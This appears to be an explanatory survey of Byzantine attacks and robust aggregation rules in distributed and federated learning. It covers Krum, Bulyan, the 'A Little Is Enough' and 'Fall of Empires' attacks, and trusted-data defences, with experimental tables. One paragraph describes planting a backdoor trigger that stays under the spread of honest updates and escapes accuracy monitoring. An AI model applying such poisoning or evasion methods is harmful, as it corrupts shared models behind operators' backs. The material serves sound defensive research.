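El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, attacked rules that choose vectors by distance. A small difference in every parameter can produce the same distance as a large difference in one, so these rules cannot tell them apart. In the example above, two honest vectors are typically √(2d) · s apart, or about 1,414. A Byzantine worker can take the honest mean, add 1,000 to one entry, and still be no further from the honest vectors than they are from one another. Honest values for that entry vary by only about 1. The amount an attacker can add to one entry is thus about √d · s, which grows with the size of the model.

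Colluding workers can deviate even further under Krum. If they all send the same vector, the distances between them are zero, which lowers their scores. With 30 honest and 27 Byzantine workers, a false vector's score covers 28 neighbours, 26 of them identical to it. If the honest noise is independent across parameters, Krum still picks the false vector when the added amount is about 5 · √d · s.

The attacker needs an estimate of the honest mean, which it can compute from its own data. The loss must also have bad regions where training can get stuck, as neural network losses do. Krum's convergence proof does not rule out such regions.

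El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on two image tasks. On MNIST, they used 30 honest and 27 Byzantine workers and stopped the attack after 50 rounds. Neither Krum nor the medoid had recovered 950 rounds later. Under continuous attack on CIFAR-10, with 21 honest and 18 Byzantine workers, Krum's accuracy was down 33% at round 1,000 and the medoid produced no useful model. With nine attackers among 39 workers on MNIST, both rules failed at an initial learning rate of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, although training was slow.

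Their defence, Bulyan, first selects n − 2f vectors by repeatedly applying a rule such as Krum. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values nearest to their median. This keeps each entry of the output within about s of the honest values, instead of √d · s, so an attacker can no longer make a huge change to one entry. In the same experiments, with nine attackers among 39 workers, Bulyan performed as well as averaging only the honest vectors.

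Bulyan requires n to be at least 4f + 3, so 20 workers can tolerate four attackers, whereas Krum's proof allows eight. Bulyan's bound also applies to each parameter separately, so an attacker that can shift each one by about s can still move the whole vector by √d · s by spreading the change evenly.

### A small shift in every parameter

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) uses that gap. Using only their own data, the attackers compute honest vectors, estimate the mean and standard deviation s of each parameter, and all send the mean plus z · s. This shift has no particular relation to the gradient, but it accumulates because, unlike Gaussian noise, it has the same sign in every round.

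The attackers choose z so that a few honest workers' values lie further out than their own. If 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine, they need two honest values beyond their own to form a majority of 26, which would make the false value the median. The paper's formula sets z at the point that 2 in 50 values of a normal distribution exceed, which gives z = 1.75. This is slightly optimistic, since only about one of the 26 honest workers should lie beyond that point. Baruch and colleagues used at most 1.5 in their experiments, to allow for errors in the estimates.

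Krum is vulnerable because the false vectors are identical, so the distance between any two of them is zero. At z = 1, a false vector is about as far from each honest vector as honest vectors are from one another. With ten attackers among 51 workers and independent noise, a false vector scores about 60 · d · s² and an honest one about 78 · d · s², so Krum, which selects the vector with the lowest score, picks a false one.

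On CIFAR-10, the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The table shows the results when about 20% of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. The reported falls must be relative, because accuracy can't fall 66 percentage points from 59.6%. The last column is calculated from those relative falls.

| Rule | Reported fall in accuracy | Approximate accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
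| Averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean (values nearest the median) | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Averaging did best because the honest workers diluted the shift. In a similar test on MNIST, 24% of the workers shifted their values by 1.5 s, which moved the average by only 0.36 s. The robust rules discarded many honest vectors and kept the false ones, so the false ones had more influence.

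The same method can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The attackers trained the model to answer "0" whenever an image had a bright square in its top-left corner, while staying within 0.2 s of the honest mean. On MNIST, models trained with the three robust rules gave this answer for at least 99.9% of the marked images. Their accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so an operator watching only accuracy would not have noticed the attack. With averaging, the model gave the false answer for 36.9% of the marked images.

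Later defences mostly try to reduce the spread among honest workers' vectors, which makes such attacks hard to detect. They do this with local momentum or with variance reduction, which uses earlier gradients to correct new ones. Malinovskii argues that a robust aggregation rule is not sufficient without such techniques, and describes Byz-VR-MARINA, a variance-reduced method from 2023, as having the best convergence guarantees so far. In *Bant*, however, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues used this method to train a network to detect heart abnormalities, and it failed to produce a useful model even without an attack.

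Momentum also has a limit, because too much smoothing can leave accuracy lower than no smoothing at all. Malinovsky and colleagues tested the Muon optimiser under an attack that adapts to the defence, varying the weight given to each new gradient. A lower weight means more smoothing. Accuracy was 73.4% without momentum, 82.7% with a weight of 0.3, 74.0% with 0.1 and 51.0% with 0.03.

### A small reversed vector

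The attack in *Fall of Empires*, by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, is the most similar to the omniscient attack. The Byzantine workers send −κ times the honest mean, which points in the same direction as the omniscient attack's vector, but κ can be as small as 0.1. Late in training, the honest vectors are scattered around a mean near zero. The short reversed vector is also near zero, so it can have closer neighbours than any honest vector has.

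For example, suppose the delivery firm with seven workers has reached a guess of 31 minutes. The five honest workers send 3.5, 0, 1.8, −1.1 and 2.3, which have a mean of 1.3, and the other two send −1.3κ.

| κ | Each attacker sends | Averaging | Krum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.65 | 0.74 | −0.65 | 0 |
| 5 | −6.5 | −0.93 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −1,300 | −371 | 1.8 | 0 |

At κ = 0.5, averaging still moves the quote towards 30 minutes, while Krum picks a false number and moves the quote away. At κ = 1,000, Krum is safe and averaging fails. The median stalls in every row because it depends only on how the numbers rank.

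The largest κ that works depends on the noise. In the example with a million parameters, any κ below about 99 puts −κg closer to each honest vector than the honest vectors are to one another, so even a lone attacker could make Krum select −50g. A test at κ = 10²⁰ does not reveal this weakness.

The paper's proof covers the largest number of attackers that Krum allows and assumes that honest vectors stay close enough to their mean. It also requires more than 2(κ + 2)²/κ² + 2 honest workers, which is 52 for κ = 0.5 and 884 for κ = 0.1. In the experiment, the attack also worked without meeting all these conditions. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, and started the attack after a period of normal training. With 14 honest workers, Krum failed at κ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood κ = 10. They conclude that Krum had survived the 2017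 omniscient attack because the reversed vectors were so long.

In tests with 12 Byzantine workers, the coordinate-wise median failed at both κ = 0.1 and κ = 10. It also stopped making progress when the attackers sent zeros.

The paper proposed a new definition of robustness instead of a new aggregation rule. Under this definition, a rule's expected output must never have a negative inner product with the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues had already required a positive inner product, but their guarantee for Krum stops holding near the end of training.

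### Why the worst attack depends on the rule

A small κ has little effect on plain averaging because the reversed vectors cancel only a small part of the honest sum. With 11 attackers among 25 workers and κ = 0.5, the average is 0.34g, which still points in the right direction. The average reverses only if κ exceeds 1.27. An attacker should therefore send long vectors if the server uses averaging, and vectors short enough to be selected if it uses Krum.

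The best reason for keeping the two large attacks in every test is that a test with only subtle attacks could rank averaging first, although a single long vector can ruin an average. Averaging did rank first in the experiments of Baruch and colleagues and in the milder tests by Malinovsky and colleagues. Baruch and colleagues point out that attackers don't need to know which rule the server uses. One of them can send an enormous vector in case the server averages, while the rest stay within the spread of the honest vectors.

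The large attacks are also quick to run and easy to interpret. If a supposedly robust rule fails under random vectors with σ = 200, its design or code has a serious fault. Researchers still use the reversed gradient to check for such faults, as Wang and colleagues did with κ = 5. A rule that passes should still face harder tests.

### When workers hold different data

When workers hold different data, their honest gradients also differ, which makes attacks harder to detect. The rural depot's honest gradient, for example, looked like a reversed one. Larger mini-batches and momentum do not remove these differences.

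Researchers usually create such differences artificially. Malinovsky and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 25 workers using a concentration parameter. At 0.1, most of a worker's images come from a few classes, while at 10 the workers' data are much more alike. Eight of the workers sent the honest mean multiplied by −0.1. With Muon and the geometric median, accuracy was 90.1% at a concentration of 10, 86.9% at 1 and 69.1% at 0.1. The attack was the same each time, so the drop of about 21 percentage points came from the data.

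Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, also used a concentration of 0.1. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 participants, and the server used ten per round, including two attackers. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all rounds, so the figures are lower than the final accuracy. In the "mean minus spread" attack, the attackers send the honest mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, much as in *A Little Is Enough*. In the adaptive attack, they hide the harmful part of their vector among the directions that honest updates usually take.

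| Rule | No attack | Sign flip (κ = 1) | Mean minus spread | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 57.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.9 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0 | 43.6 | 45.4 | 35.7 |
| Bulyan | 39.0 | 41.4 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| Krum | 26.8 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.4 |

Krum did almost equally badly with and without attackers. It uses one participant's vector per round, and when each participant has data from only a few classes, no single vector represents all the classes. Reporting only the accuracy under attack would have made the attackers seem responsible for a problem that came from the data.

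Both medians and the trimmed mean lost more accuracy to a plain sign flip than to the supposedly subtler attack that stays within the spread. Multi-Krum was the steadiest of the stronger rules, probably because it can drop suspicious vectors and still average several others. The Bulyan results are weaker evidence because Bulyan needs at least 11 workers to handle two attackers, and the server used ten. Bulyan also scored higher under attack than without one, so differences of two or three points in this table may be due to chance.

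Some defences try to learn which participants to trust. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) treat each participant's weight in the average as another quantity to optimise, and limit how many weights can be above zero. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 200 participants, assigning 90% of the images of each class to one group. When 40% of participants sent inverted gradients, their method reached 59.4% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for the best existing rule, and variants of the geometric median and centred clipping diverged. Against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, their method only matched the strongest existing rules.

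### Recent comparisons

Malinovsky and colleagues ran several reversed and subtle attacks under the same conditions, with five of 25 workers Byzantine and a concentration of 0.1. The server combined the vectors with the geometric median, then either scaled the whole update to a fixed length or kept only the sign of each entry. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Fixed-length updates | Sign updates |
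|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.3 |
| Copying an honest worker | 44.3 | 49.0 |
| Reversed mean, κ = 0.1 | 42.3 | 47.2 |
| Reversed mean, κ = 1 | 34.8 | 41.6 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 34.4 | 43.3 |
| Adaptive | 30.4 | 41.3 |

The geometric median averages out differences among honest workers better than Krum does, so the smaller κ was the weaker attack here. Copying an honest worker's vector did some damage because it gave that worker's data too much influence. Inspecting vectors one at a time could not reveal this attack, since the copied vector was genuine.

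Average accuracy can hide much of the harm. With Muon in place of these two methods, the adaptive attack reduced average accuracy from 88.0% to 74.0%, but accuracy on the worst of the ten classes fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

Molodtsov and colleagues included random vectors in their comparison. Five hospitals trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart recordings. The score in the table combines two rates: the share of patients with the condition whom the network detects, and the share of patients without it whom the network clears. A perfect network scores 1, and one that gives every patient the same answer scores 0.

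| Method | No attack | Random vectors, 3 of 5 | Reversed mean, κ = 0.5, 4 of 5 | *A Little Is Enough*, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.956 | 0.348 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| Centred clipping | 0.949 | 0.580 | 0.084 | 0.530 |
| Centred clipping after mixing | 0.954 | 0.562 | 0.027 | 0.876 |
| FLTrust | 0.952 | 0.617 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| Bant | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

"Mixing" means averaging each vector with its nearest neighbours before clipping. FLTrust weights each vector by how well it agrees with a gradient the server computes on its own data. Bant gives more weight to vectors that lower the loss on a small set of recordings held by the server, here 100 from a public collection.

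The number of attackers differs between columns, so the table does not show which attack is strongest. In two columns the attackers are a majority, which rules such as centred clipping cannot handle even in theory. With four attackers out of five, even κ = 0.5 reverses the average, to −0.2g. Only the last column has an honest majority, and there averaging did very badly, unlike in the 2019 result. One difference is that 40% of the workers were attackers instead of 20%. Another is the Adam optimiser, which, like AdamW, rescales each parameter's step and may therefore have enlarged a small but persistent shift.

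*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared noise, sign flips and two attacks that move the false vector as far as a distance check would allow. Min-Max keeps the false vector no further from any honest vector than the two most distant honest vectors are from each other. Min-Sum applies a similar limit to the total distance. With 30% of the workers malicious, these two attacks did the most damage. Under them, methods based on the geometric median could not train an image classifier effectively on CIFAR-100, although the same methods had come close to the best results under some of the simpler attacks.

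Their "noise injection" differs from the Gaussian attack despite its description. Each attacker multiplies its own update by one random number with mean zero and variance 3. The resulting vector points in the same direction as the honest update in half the rounds and in the opposite direction in the other half, and its length is usually ordinary. Results for this attack are therefore not directly comparable with results for the Gaussian attack at σ = 200.

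Xiao and colleagues' method, like Bant, checks each update against a trusted dataset on the server, and it kept training even with 60% of the workers malicious. The check does not depend on most workers agreeing, so hiding among honest vectors no longer helps the attacker much. Its weakness is its reliance on the trusted data. When the researchers removed three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from the server's dataset, accuracy fell because the direction used to check updates was then wrong for those classes.
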